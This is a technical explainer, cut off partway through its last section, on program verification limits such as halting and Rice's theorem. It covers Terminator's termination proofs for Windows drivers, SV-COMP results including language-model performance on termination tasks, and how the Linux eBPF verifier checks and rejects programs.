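# Checking AI-written code when program properties are undecidable

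## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves open

Program verification means proving what a program will do on every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. No fully general method for producing such proofs exists. Even whether a program will ever stop is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program in finite time. This limit applies equally to code written by AI models and code written by people. Verification tools still work, some of them on large commercial software, because the theorems rule out only a single method that succeeds on all programs, and a tool can be useful without doing that.

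### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. Suppose somebody has written a function `halts` that solves it: the function takes a program, always returns, and returns true exactly when the program stops. Then anyone can write this:

```
define P():
    if halts(P): loop forever
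    stop
```

If `halts(P)` returns true, P enters the loop and never stops. If it returns false, P skips the loop and stops. Both possible answers are wrong, so no such function exists. Strachey (1965) published this version in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, having forgotten the details of a proof Alan Turing had told him.

P refers to itself by name, which can look like cheating. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) avoid this with a program q that takes any program p as input. It uses the supposed checker to find out whether p stops when given its own text, then does the opposite. When q is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. Hamkins and Nenu also correct the usual history, pointing out that Turing's 1936 paper never mentions halting and that the machines in it are meant to run forever. Turing did prove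 that no algorithm decides whether a program will ever print a given symbol, a problem of equal difficulty. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem".

The undecidability proof shows how to use any given checker to construct a program on which that checker fails. A different checker may handle that program correctly. Any one program on any one input either stops or runs forever, so one of two useless checkers, the one that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no", is right about it. Undecidability means that no single method works for all of the infinitely many possible programs. It leaves open whether somebody can prove that a particular device driver returns.

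Real computers have finite memory, which makes halting decidable in principle when they run deterministically and without outside input. Such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. But a memory of a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so a program could run far too long for anyone to wait for a state to repeat.

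### Rice's theorem

Undecidability extends beyond halting. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm decides any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some do not. It is a property of behaviour if two programs that respond identically to every input always either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is one example. "Contains an if statement" is a property of the program's text, so a text search can check it.

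The theorem follows from the halting problem. Take the property "prints the password at some point", and suppose a function `leaks` decides it. For any program A and input x, write a new program:

```
define T():
    run A on x, with its output switched off
    print the password
```

T prints the password exactly when A stops on x. So `leaks(T)` reveals whether A stops on x, for every A and x, and no function can do that. We only need to write out T's text and pass it to `leaks`, without running T.

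The argument doesn't depend on the password. We can replace the last line with any program F that has the property in question. T then behaves like F if A halts, and like a silent endless loop if it doesn't. If the endless loop lacks the property, a method for deciding whether T has it would also decide whether A halts. If the endless loop has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. Meeting a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, is also a property of behaviour, so the same argument applies to it.

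Admitting only programs that are certain to stop does not, in general, make their properties decidable. Rice showed that the undecidability result also holds for functions that always return a value, and even for the much narrower class of primitive recursive functions, roughly those that need only loops whose number of passes is known before the loop starts.

```
define B(n):
    run A on x for n steps
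    return 1 if A has stopped by then, otherwise 0
```

B stops on every input, but deciding whether it returns 1 for some n is again the halting problem for A. A restricted language can thus guarantee termination and still leave other questions undecidable. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions," and practical verification has relied on such methods since.

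### What a checker has to give up

In notes for a University of Oregon course, a checker is sound if every program it approves has the property, and complete if it approves every program that has the property. A checker that was sound, complete and certain to finish on every program would decide the property, because it would approve exactly the programs that have it. Rice's theorem rules this out, so every checker for arbitrary programs must lack at least one of the three qualities.

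A checker that gives up soundness can work much like an ordinary test suite, running the program a thousand times and approving it if nothing goes wrong. If each run has a time limit and the property is one such as "never divides by zero", the checker always finishes and approves every program that has the property, but it also approves programs that would first fail on a later run.

A checker without completeness rejects some good programs. For example, a compiler's type checker usually rejects code that might add a number to a piece of text, even if that line is in a branch that can never execute. A warning about a fault that cannot occur in any run is a false alarm. When a property is undecidable, a sound checker that always finishes must raise false alarms on some programs.

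The remaining option is to let the checker run forever on some programs. To check whether a program stops on input x, the checker runs it on x and approves it if it stops. Every program that stops on x is eventually approved, and no other program is. If a program hasn't stopped yet, the user can't tell from the wait alone whether it will stop later or never.

No sound and complete checker exists for the property "stops on every input", even if the checker may run forever on programs that lack the property. To see why, suppose there were one. Take any program A and input x, and let C be a program that, given n, runs A on x for n steps, then loops forever if A has stopped and stops if it has not. C stops on every input exactly when A never stops on x, so the checker would eventually approve C exactly when A runs forever on x. Running the checker on C alongside A on x would then decide whether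 A halts on x, which no program can do for every A and x. Every sound termination checker also misses infinitely many programs that stop on every input, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a list of them would make it complete.

The University of Oregon course presents the limit as a choice of any two out of automatic, terminating and exact. The example of C shows that this slightly overstates what is possible, since sometimes no check can be both automatic and exact, even without a guarantee of termination. But the word "automatic" is useful because it suggests that help can come from outside the tool.

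### The answer "unknown"

Most practical tools may answer "unknown", but must be right whenever they answer yes or no. The diagonal argument does not rule out such a tool. If `halts(P)` returns "unknown", P skips the loop and stops, so the tool has failed to recognise a program that halts but has not given a wrong answer. A tool that always answered "unknown" would also meet this requirement, so a useful tool must answer "unknown" rarely on the programs people write. The theorems do not determine how rarely a tool can do so on those programs, so it has to be measured.

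Slides from a 2025 course at Brown University use the same approach with two answers, where true means "definitely halts" and false means "might halt". If the user rejects every program that gets an "unknown", the checking process stays sound but sends some good programs back to the programmers. Accepting programs with that result makes the process unsound, whatever the tool guarantees.

### Three ways out

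Restricting the programming language is one way to make "unknown" results rarer, so that programs with hard-to-check behaviour are impossible to write or easy to spot in the source code.

```
for i from 1 to 100:
    total = total + i
print total
```

If the language has only loops of this kind, with a fixed number of passes and no way for the body to change `i`, every program in it stops. The checker doesn't need to determine what the code computes. But programmers have to rewrite or abandon any program that needs an open-ended loop.

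Another is to approximate, replacing exact values with a rougher description that covers every possible run.

```
x = input()          # any whole number
y = x * x            # zero or more
z = 100 / (y + 1)    # divisor is one or more
```

An analyser that tracks only such ranges can prove that this code never divides by zero, for all infinitely many values of `x` at once (assuming whole numbers of unlimited size). If the divisor were `x - x + 1`, it would always equal one, but the analyser would treat `x - x` as any number minus any number and raise a false alarm.

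The third is to have a person or another program supply the part of the proof that the checker cannot find.

```
x = 10; y = 0
while x > 0:              # hint: x + y = 10 and x >= 0
    x = x - 1; y = y + 1
```

The hint is an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the head of the loop. The checker confirms that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, `x` is no longer above zero, and the invariant rules out a negative `x`, so `x` is 0 and `y` is 10. Real tools often combine all three methods.

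### Certificates and solvers

A hint of this sort is a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer and that a simple program can check. The halting problem shows that a certificate can be much harder to find than to check. A certificate for "A stops on x" can be a number of steps, say 4,812. The checker runs A on x for 4,812 steps and sees whether it has stopped, so the check always finishes. The only general way to find the number is to try larger and larger values, and no algorithm can calculate in general how many steps are enough. If one could, running A for that many steps would decide whether it halts.

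Formal proofs work the same way. A proof is a finite list of steps, and a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The search for a proof has no such bound. No trustworthy system of certificates can cover every case, either. If every program that runs forever had a certificate of that fact, one could run a program while searching through all possible certificates, and eventually either the program would halt or a certificate would turn up. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Some true statements about programs therefore have no proof in a given system, which makes the system incomplete but does not make it unsound.

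Dividing the work between suggesting proof steps and checking them is an old idea. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a computer program to a proof that the halting problem is unsolvable for programs in a small language called Pure LISP. They suggested function definitions and intermediate lemmas, and the program did the checking. A bad hint fails, so the check works the same way whether hints come from a logician, a search program or an AI model. But the checker and the statement it checks must still be right.

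A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, does much of the routine checking. A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are only true or false, and an SMT solver also handles numbers, arrays and other data. To prove a claim, one gives the solver the claim's negation. For the loop above, the solver looks for whole numbers x and y such that x + y = 10 and x > 0, but either (x − 1) + (y + 1) differs from 10 or x − 1 is negative. It determines that none exist, so a pass through the loop preserves the hint. If such numbers existed, the solver would have returned them, and anyone could have checked them by substitution.

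The SAT question is decidable because n true-or-false variables have only 2^n combinations, and a program can try them all. This takes too long as n grows, so solvers rely on ways of discarding many combinations at once. Whole-number formulas that use only addition and comparison are also decidable. Unrestricted multiplication of whole-number variables makes the question undecidable, and an SMT solver given such formulas may run out of time or return "unknown".

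### "Never" and "eventually"

Properties of behaviour also differ in what would refute them. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The program never divides by zero" is a safety property, while "every request eventually gets a reply" and "the program terminates" are liveness properties.

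Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σ for a complete run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite partial run and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
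- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A safety violation thus happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A test run that reaches a division by zero refutes "never divides by zero". A test of a liveness property always stops after some finite execution α, and by definition some continuation of α would satisfy the property. A server that has not replied after an hour might still reply in the next second.

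The continuation β in the definition can be any sequence of states, including ones the program could never produce. No test run can therefore refute termination, but a person who reads the code and sees an endless loop can refute it by reasoning about the program. A property with a deadline, such as "replies within five seconds", is a safety property because a test can observe five seconds passing without a reply.

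Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For a program that computes an answer, full correctness means that it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it eventually stops (liveness). A safety proof uses an invariant, while a termination proof usually uses a ranking function, a quantity that decreases with every pass through a loop and cannot decrease forever.

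## Proving that Windows device drivers terminate: Terminator and its successors

A device driver is the part of an operating system that controls a piece of hardware, such as a disk or a serial port. Windows calls a driver's "dispatch routines" to handle requests and relies on them to return. If one of them hangs, the device stops responding, and other software may hang or crash with it. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006), in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, presented Terminator, a tool that searches for proofs that such routines always return. Their opening example is a Windows serial-port driver that might not. Its main loop, much simplified, looks like this:

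```
count = 0
while count < wanted:
    status = request_one_byte_from_lower_driver()
    if status is an error: return
    count = count + bytes_received
```

The driver gets each byte through a second driver. If the second driver reports success but delivers zero bytes, `count` stays the same and the loop can run forever. The loop may also keep acquiring and releasing memory and locks at high priority, which strains the rest of the system. Ordinary tests would miss this unless somebody happened to pair the driver with one that misbehaves in this way.

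Cook and colleagues allowed the tool to return "unknown", so its usefulness depended on how often it would do so on real drivers. In those cases, the tool prints a warning with a path through the program that it could not rule out as an endless loop, and a programmer decides whether the path is a real bug.

### Ranking functions

In 1949, Alan Turing proposed the classic way to prove termination, which is to find a ranking function for each loop. A ranking function is a whole-number function f of the program's variables such that, if a pass through the loop starts in state s and ends in state s′, then f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s′) ≤ f(s) − 1. A whole number cannot keep falling by at least one without dropping below zero, so the loop must end.

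```
i = 10000; j = 1
while i - j >= 1:
    j = j + 1
    i = i - 1
```

Here f = i − j works. It starts at 9,999, is at least 1 whenever a pass begins, and falls by 2 each time, so the loop ends after 5,000 passes. This function is linear, meaning it only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the variables. If a single path around a loop uses only linear arithmetic, a program can find a linear ranking function for it, if one exists, by solving a system of inequalities.

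Many loops have no such function:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() == 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = input()        # any whole number
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

This loop always ends, assuming that each call to `input` returns. Nothing raises x, so the program can take the first branch only finitely often, and y counts down between those passes. But no whole-number ranking function exists, linear or otherwise. Suppose f were one. From x = 1 and any positive y, the program can take the second branch y times in a row, so f(1, y) must be at least y − 1. From x = 2 and y = 1, one pass can lead to x = 1 with any value of y. So f(2, 1) would have to be at least y for every y, which is impossible for a whole number.

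One remedy is to compare values of the pair (x, y) in dictionary order, looking at x first and at y only when x is unchanged. This is a lexicographic ranking function, and finding one means finding both its components and their order. In a driver with dozens of loops and thousands of lines, finding a single argument that covers everything becomes very hard, though checking one is fairly easy.

### How Terminator builds a proof

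Terminator moves the difficulty from the search to the check. It collects several simple ranking functions, in no particular order, and then checks that together they cover everything the loop can do. For a given loop it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of ranking functions.
2. Use a safety checker to search for a path that reaches the head of the loop, goes round one or more times, and returns without any function on the list having fallen.
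3. If no such path exists, report that the loop terminates.
4. If there is one, treat the trip round the loop as a small program that repeats forever, and look for a ranking function for that program alone. If the search succeeds, add the function to the list and go back to step 2. If it fails, report the path as a possible bug.

For the loop above, the list starts empty, so any trip around the loop is a counterexample. The safety checker might first return one pass through the second branch, where y is positive and falls by one, so y goes on the list. The next search finds a pass through the first branch, where x falls but y may rise, so x goes on the list too. The third search finds no counterexample, because a trip that uses the first branch at least once lowers x, and any other trip lowers y.

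Terminator performs step 2 by rewriting the program. It adds variables that can hold a copy of an earlier state, and an assertion that compares this copy with the current state:

```
saved = false
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if saved:
        assert (x < old_x and old_x > 0) or (y < old_y and old_y > 0)
    else if choose():
        old_x = x; old_y = y; saved = true
    ... original loop body ...
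```

The function `choose` may return true or false, and the safety checker must check both cases. The copy can therefore come from any visit to the loop head, and the assertion covers every later visit. Termination is a liveness property, but "the assertion never fails" is a safety property, so Cook and colleagues could reuse Microsoft's existing safety checker for drivers, which works by abstraction refinement.

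A poor guess in step 4 does no harm. The only requirement is that the new function cannot fall forever, and if it is useless, the safety checker will produce another counterexample. Mistakes about pointers are also harmless. The part of Terminator that searches for ranking functions has no model of memory, so it may wrongly treat two expressions as referring to the same variable, but the next safety check exposes the mistake.

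To save time, Terminator first analyses each loop as if it could start in any state, ignoring the code before it. If that fails, it starts from the beginning of the function that contains the loop, and if that also fails, from the beginning of the program. Many loops can be analysed without any context, so the tool can skip most of the driver for them.

### Why one pass is not enough

It may seem enough to check that every single pass lowers some function on the list. This loop shows why it isn't:

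```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if input() == 1:
        x = x - 1; y = y + 1
    else:
        x = x + 1; y = y - 1
```

Every pass lowers x or y, but if the input alternates, the program returns to its starting values after every second pass and never stops. So the check has to compare states that are any number of passes apart. In this example, neither x nor y is lower after two passes, so Terminator would reject the list containing x and y.

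*Transition Invariants* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004) supplied the theory behind Terminator. Let R be the relation between each program state and the next. Its transitive closure, R⁺, links each state to every state the program can reach from it in one or more steps. A relation is well-founded if there is no infinite sequence of states in which each state is related to the next. For example, if x is an integer, the relation "x was above zero and is now lower" is well-founded. A transition invariant is a relation that contains every pair in R⁺ whose earlier state can occur in a real run. The paper proves that a program terminates exactly when it has a transition invariant that is a finite union of well-founded relations, T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ.

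The proof that such a T guarantees termination uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose the program had an infinite run s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. For any i < j, the program reaches sⱼ from sᵢ, so the pair lies in at least one of the n relations. We colour the pair with the number of one such relation. By Ramsey's theorem, if we colour all pairs from an infinite set with finitely many colours, some infinite subset has all its pairs in one colour. This gives an infinite sequence of states from the run, each related to the next by the same Tₖ. But Tₖ is well-founded, so no such sequence exists. T must cover R⁺ and not only R because every pair of states in the run needs a colour, however far apart the two states are.

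The theorem works in both directions, so every terminating program has a proof of this kind, but no tool can always find it. The safety check is undecidable in general, the loop of guessing and checking may never end, and a tool that looks only for linear functions can miss a proof that needs a nonlinear one.

### The driver experiments

Cook and colleagues ran Terminator on the 23 drivers that Microsoft used to test its Static Driver Verifier. Each driver had 5 to 10 dispatch routines, and the largest had about 35,000 lines of code. A model of the surrounding operating system called the routines in every possible way. In seven of the drivers, Terminator found a total of eight bugs that developers on the Windows kernel team confirmed. One was the serial-port loop, for which Terminator printed a 2,531-step path from the start of the model to the endless loop.

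Terminator also produced 65 false alarms, so only about one report in nine was a real bug. Seven of the 23 drivers produced no reports, which means Terminator proved that they terminate under the model's assumptions. Somebody had to read the warnings for the other 16. Most of the false alarms came from loops that step through a linked list, a chain of records in which each points to the next. Such a loop stops at the end of the chain, but the program contains no number that counts down, and Terminator could build ranking functions only from numbers. The rest came from operations on individual bits, which the tool approximated too roughly. Cook and colleagues report that a driver's developer could easily recognise most of these false alarms.

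Run times ranged from five seconds to 44 hours. Twenty of the drivers took less than five hours in total, and the other three took 32, 34 and 44 hours. Two of those three were the largest in the set, but the third, the serial-port driver, had only 5,500 lines and took 34 hours. Another driver, with 16,000 lines, took 24 minutes. Terminator spent almost all its time on the safety check. In *Termination Analysis with Compositional Transition Invariants* (2010), Kroening, Sharygina and colleagues called that check the bottleneck of such provers and proposed a lighter one.

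### The termination category of SV-COMP

Since 2012 the annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, has compared verification tools on shared sets of programs with known answers. Most of the programs are small and self-contained, so the results don't show how a tool would perform on a 35,000-line driver.

*Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) sorts the tools in the termination category into those that construct transition invariants, those that look for ranking functions (often lexicographic ones), and those that turn termination into a safety question. A tool of the third kind can handle a program with finitely many states by saving a state at the head of a loop and checking that the program never returns to it. This works because such a program can run forever only by repeating a state.

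Whether a program terminates can also depend on the computer's limited number formats. The loop `while i <= n: i = i + 1` ends for every n if integers can grow without limit. With 32-bit unsigned integers and n = 4,294,967,295, the largest value that fits, i wraps around to 0 after reaching n and the loop never ends. The termination category therefore includes a group of programs that depend on bit-precise arithmetic.

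A correct answer of "terminates" earns 2 points, and a wrong one loses 32. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if it comes with a certificate that an independent tool confirms, and a wrong one loses 16. "Unknown" scores zero. A tool therefore gains points on average by answering "terminates" only if that answer has more than about a 94% chance (32/34) of being right. The penalty is heavy because a wrong "terminates" could allow a program that hangs to be put into use.

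*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports the 2026 competition's results on 2,146 termination tasks, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time. PROTON won with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, earned on 1,780 tasks. UAutomizer scored 2,616 points on 1,558 tasks, and AProVE scored 2,077 on 1,011. None of the three called a non-terminating program terminating, and together they raised one false alarm.

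This is far better than Terminator's record of false alarms, although the programs were different and many tasks remained unsolved. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports that PROTON uses a sound search for repeated loop states to show non-termination, and otherwise falls back on "high-confidence" termination checks from another tool, VeriFuzz. Some of its "terminates" answers may therefore be well-supported guesses rather than proofs. The competition did not penalise this, because in 2026 it did not require a valid certificate for "terminates" answers.

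### Language models on the same programs

Sultan and colleagues tested five language models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 termination category. The prompt outlined the scoring, asked whether each program terminates on all inputs, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. For a program that can run forever, the model also had to supply a certificate, a graph describing the endless path, and UAutomizer then checked the certificate. For a program that terminates, the model only had to answer "true".

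Each model answered 20 times per program, and Sultan and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they picked one answer at random. In the second, they drew ten of the 20, ignored any "unknown" answers, and used the verdict the rest agreed on, or "unknown" if they disagreed. They repeated both procedures 100 times, averaged the scores, and compared them with the official 2025 results of the three leading tools.

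| Model or tool | Single answer | Ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came behind only PROTON with ten votes per program, but both fell below UAutomizer with single answers. Voting helps because a model's mistakes often vary between attempts, and when its votes disagree, the result is an "unknown", which carries no penalty, rather than a heavily penalized wrong answer. GPT-5's votes disagreed on about 3% of programs, Claude's on 8% and Qwen's on 23%.

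The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. The competition weights four groups of programs equally, although the group with bit-precise arithmetic has only 34 programs and the largest has about 1,820. After weighting, a wrong answer of "terminates" loses about 548 points in the small group and about 10 in the large one. GPT-5 trailed PROTON by 165 points, so a single program in the small group could have changed the order. The models also ran on different hardware from the tools and without the tools' limits on processor time.

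GPT-5 did worse on longer programs. The programs it correctly called terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), while those it wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500. It also failed on 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by reporting endless loops that did not exist. It made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

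The programs and their expected answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue that memorization does not explain the results, because scores did not drop when they renamed functions and variables. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, but the models could still have recalled a program's structure. On the other hand, both leading models date from 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so current models can probably do better than these scores.

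The models did worst at producing certificates. When they correctly judged that a program could run forever, GPT-5's certificate passed the check in only 41.4% of cases and Claude's in 40.7%. Formatting errors explain little of this, since GPT-5 made none and Claude made them about 5% of the time. Most rejected graphs were well formed but did not describe an endless run that UAutomizer could confirm. The competition accepts a certificate if any of several checkers confirms it, so the models might have done somewhat better there. The certificate format may also have contributed to the low pass rates. *Non-termination Witnesses and their Validation* (2025) introduced a new format because none of the existing ones had a clear definition for non-termination.

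Sultan and colleagues also tried an easier way to state the evidence, asking the models for a formula that describes exactly the inputs that make a program run forever. For a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even, the answer would be "x is even". The solver Z3 compared each formula with a human-written one. On 40 short non-terminating programs, Claude got 87% right at the first attempt, against 80% with the graph format. On 40 harder programs with products and squares, it got 77% right. So the models can often explain why a short program hangs, and the low figure for the full set must partly reflect longer programs. The formula is easier to read than a graph, but an auditor with new code has no human-written answer to compare it with and would still have to prove that those inputs make the program run forever.

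### What an auditor can do with a verdict

Competition organisers can score a bare "terminates" verdict because they already have the right answer, but an auditor checking new code can rely only on the tool's past error rate. A checker that just breaks even on points under the SV-COMP rules gets about 6 of every 100 "terminates" verdicts wrong. The rate may be higher on new code than on the benchmark, especially if somebody wrote the code to mislead the checker. Taking ten votes from one model doesn't solve this, because they can all make the same mistake. If that model also wrote the code, its verdict may repeat the mistake it made in the program.

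A certificate avoids these problems, and checking one can be fast. In the 2026 competition, a checker called Witch gave correct results on 1,298 certificates of non-termination in about 23 minutes of processor time, or roughly a second each.

Certificates for "terminates" took longer to arrive. Beyer and colleagues note that none of the available exchange formats for software verifiers supported them until their own, which uses transition invariants. For the loop earlier in this section in which `input` can reset y, a certificate could be:

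```
(x < old_x and old_x > 0)
or (x <= old_x and y < old_y and old_y > 0)
```

To check the formula, a solver first confirms that one pass from any state inside the loop makes it true. The solver then confirms that if the formula is true between an old state and the current one, it stays true after one more pass. If x was already lower, it remains lower. If only y was lower, the next pass lowers either x or y. By induction, the formula holds after any number of passes. The clause `x <= old_x` is necessary because without it the solver would have to allow for x having risen since the old state. Finally, the checker confirms that each half of the formula is well-founded, because neither x nor y can keep falling forever while staying above zero.

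Beyer and colleagues tested the format with four verifiers on programs known to terminate. Depending on the verifier, between 74% and 98% of certificates passed at least one independent check. Using certificates from UAutomizer, one checker in the tool CPAchecker confirmed termination for 167 programs that CPAchecker could not prove terminating by itself. Most failures involved the analyser Goblint. It produced about 12 invariants per program, mostly for programs with at most two loops, so checkers often ran out of time or memory. In SV-COMP 2026, 11 verifiers produced termination certificates in the new format and 4 checkers processed them, as a demonstration that did not affect scores.

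A language model could also supply such a certificate. The January 2026 study did not require one from its five models, so every "terminates" answer they gave came without a certificate. Before weighting, those answers accounted for about four fifths of the available points.

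## Admitting only code that can be checked: the Linux eBPF verifier

Terminator left the final decision to a programmer, who could read a warning and judge that the driver was fine. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is stricter with certain small programs that users ask it to run. If its checker, called the verifier, cannot show that such a program is safe, the kernel refuses to load it, even though the program may be safe.

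Users write these programs for eBPF, a small instruction set for adding functions to a running kernel. Each program runs in response to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet, according to *BPF Architecture*, a guide from Cilium, a networking project built on eBPF. If an ordinary program writes to a wrong address, the kernel can stop that program and keep running. The same mistake inside the kernel can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it, and an endless loop there can hang a processor. A timeline in *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) dates the verifier to September 2014.

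### How the verifier checks a program

The page *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation describes two steps. The verifier first examines the program's jumps and rejects any program with instructions that can never execute. It then follows the paths through the program from the first instruction, simulating each instruction on descriptions of values instead of actual values. For each register (one of eleven slots that hold the values a program is working on), it records whether the register is still unwritten, holds a plain number, or holds a pointer to a particular kind of memory. For numbers, it also records any bits whose values are certain, and it tracks the smallest and largest possible values, which is called interval analysis.

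Here is a fragment adapted from the documentation, which reads two bytes from a network packet:

```
1: r4 = address of the packet's end
2: r3 = address of the packet's start
3: r5 = r3
4: r5 = r5 + 14
5: if r5 > r4: go to exit
6: r0 = the two bytes at r3 + 12
```

After line 2, r3 is a packet pointer with no bytes marked as safe to read, because the packet might be empty. Line 5 splits the analysis into two paths. One exits the program. On the other, r5 is at most r4, so the packet has at least 14 bytes, and the verifier marks the 14 bytes from r3 onwards as safe. Line 6 reads bytes 12 and 13, counting from zero, so the verifier accepts it. Without line 5, the verifier would reject line 6, even if every packet on that network were longer than 14 bytes.

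The verifier updates a value's range as it follows the program's calculations. A byte read from the packet lies between 0 and 255, so multiplying it by 14 gives a result between 0 and 3,570. If the program then tests whether the result is greater than 8, the verifier continues with 9 to 3,570 on one path and 0 to 8 on the other.

Twenty tests in a row can produce over a million paths, so the verifier also prunes paths it doesn't need to check. When it reaches an instruction it has visited before, it compares the current state with the states it has already found safe there. If one of them covers the current state, it stops following the path. For example, if the rest of the program is safe whenever r1 is between 0 and 100, it is also safe when r1 is between 5 and 10. The comparison ignores registers that the rest of the program never reads.

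### Limits and loops

The verifier simulates at most one million instructions per program, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. This total covers all paths, so a short program with many branches can exceed it. Unprivileged users may load programs of at most 4,096 instructions, and every program gets only 512 bytes of stack, the memory for its local variables. The million-instruction limit guarantees that the check finishes, but it also makes the verifier incomplete, meaning that it rejects some safe programs because they take too long to analyse.

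The rules for loops have loosened over time, as eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes:

| Kernel version | What programmers can write | How the verifier deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5.3 | No loops; the compiler writes out the body a fixed number of times | Checks code without loops |
| 5.3 | Ordinary loops with a limited number of passes | Simulates every pass |
| 5.17 | A call to a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times | Relies on the kernel function to stop |
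| 6.4 | Loops driven by a kernel "iterator", which supplies the next item or reports that none is left | Checks two states |

*bpf: introduce bounded loops* (Starovoitov, 2019) made the change in version 5.3. The verifier needs no ranking function because it simulates the whole loop and checks whether it exits. But a loop of 100 iterations, with 20 instructions and a few branches in each, uses a few thousand of the one million instructions the verifier is allowed to process.

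Iterators let the verifier avoid this work by using an invariant. The verifier first checks the case in which no item is left, then simulates one pass. If the state at the next request for an item is one the verifier has already covered, further passes add nothing new to check, and the loop body is safe however often it runs. The loop terminates because the kernel guarantees that every iterator eventually runs out.

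In 2026, the verifier still simulated ordinary loops one iteration at a time. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presented a prototype that calculates how registers change in each iteration. If `i` counts from 0 to 1,000, the prototype gives it the range 0 to 999 at the start of the loop and visits the loop twice instead of 1,000 times. Zingerman tested it on about 6,700 programs, 382 of which had needed more than 10,000 simulated instructions. For 89 of those 382, the work fell by more than half. But the prototype rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepted, five of them because they reached the million-instruction limit.

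### A correct program that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that stores two stack traces (records of which functions are currently running) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

```
used = get_stack(buffer, 800)          # first trace, at most 800 bytes
if used < 0: return                    # an error occurred
get_stack(buffer + used, 800 - used)   # second trace, in the space left
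```

The second trace starts at byte `used` and has at most 800 − `used` bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the start and the length separately. Each lies between 0 and 800, so the verifier calculates that the end lies between 0 and 1,600. Since 1,600 is outside the buffer, it rejects the program. The analyser in the first section failed to show that `x - x` is zero for the same reason.

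A programmer can avoid this by giving each trace a fixed half of the buffer. The second call then becomes `get_stack(buffer + 400, 400)`, which ends at exactly 800. The new program is easier to check but slightly worse, because it cuts off a 500-byte trace even when the other half of the buffer is nearly empty.

Loops often need similar treatment. A packet's length field can hold any value up to 65,535, so a loop over the whole packet with 16 instructions per pass would already exceed a million simulated instructions. eBPF Docs recommends a cap:

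```
max = packet_length
if max > 100: max = 100
for i from 0 to max - 1:
    ... examine byte i ...
```

This passes the verifier, but the program no longer examines anything after the first 100 bytes. If it is searching for malicious content, an attacker can put that content after that point.

*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of 235 refusals, reproduced from online questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44 the source code was correct, and the remedy was to change the compiler's behaviour (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). In one of the compiler cases, the program properly checked a pointer against the end of the packet, but the compiler rearranged the code so that the verifier treated a value as a plain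 number where it needed a pointer.

### Verifying the verifier

The protection depends on the ranges being right. If the verifier calculates that a register holds at most 10 when it can hold 11, it may approve an access just past the end of a buffer. Similar errors have let unsafe programs into the kernel.

Let A and B be the sets of values that two registers may hold, and let C be the set the verifier calculates for their sum. This range calculation is sound if x + y is in C for every x in A and every y in B. The details of machine arithmetic make this condition hard to meet. For example, adding 1 to the largest unsigned 64-bit number gives 0, so a rule that just added 1 to both ends of a range would be wrong.

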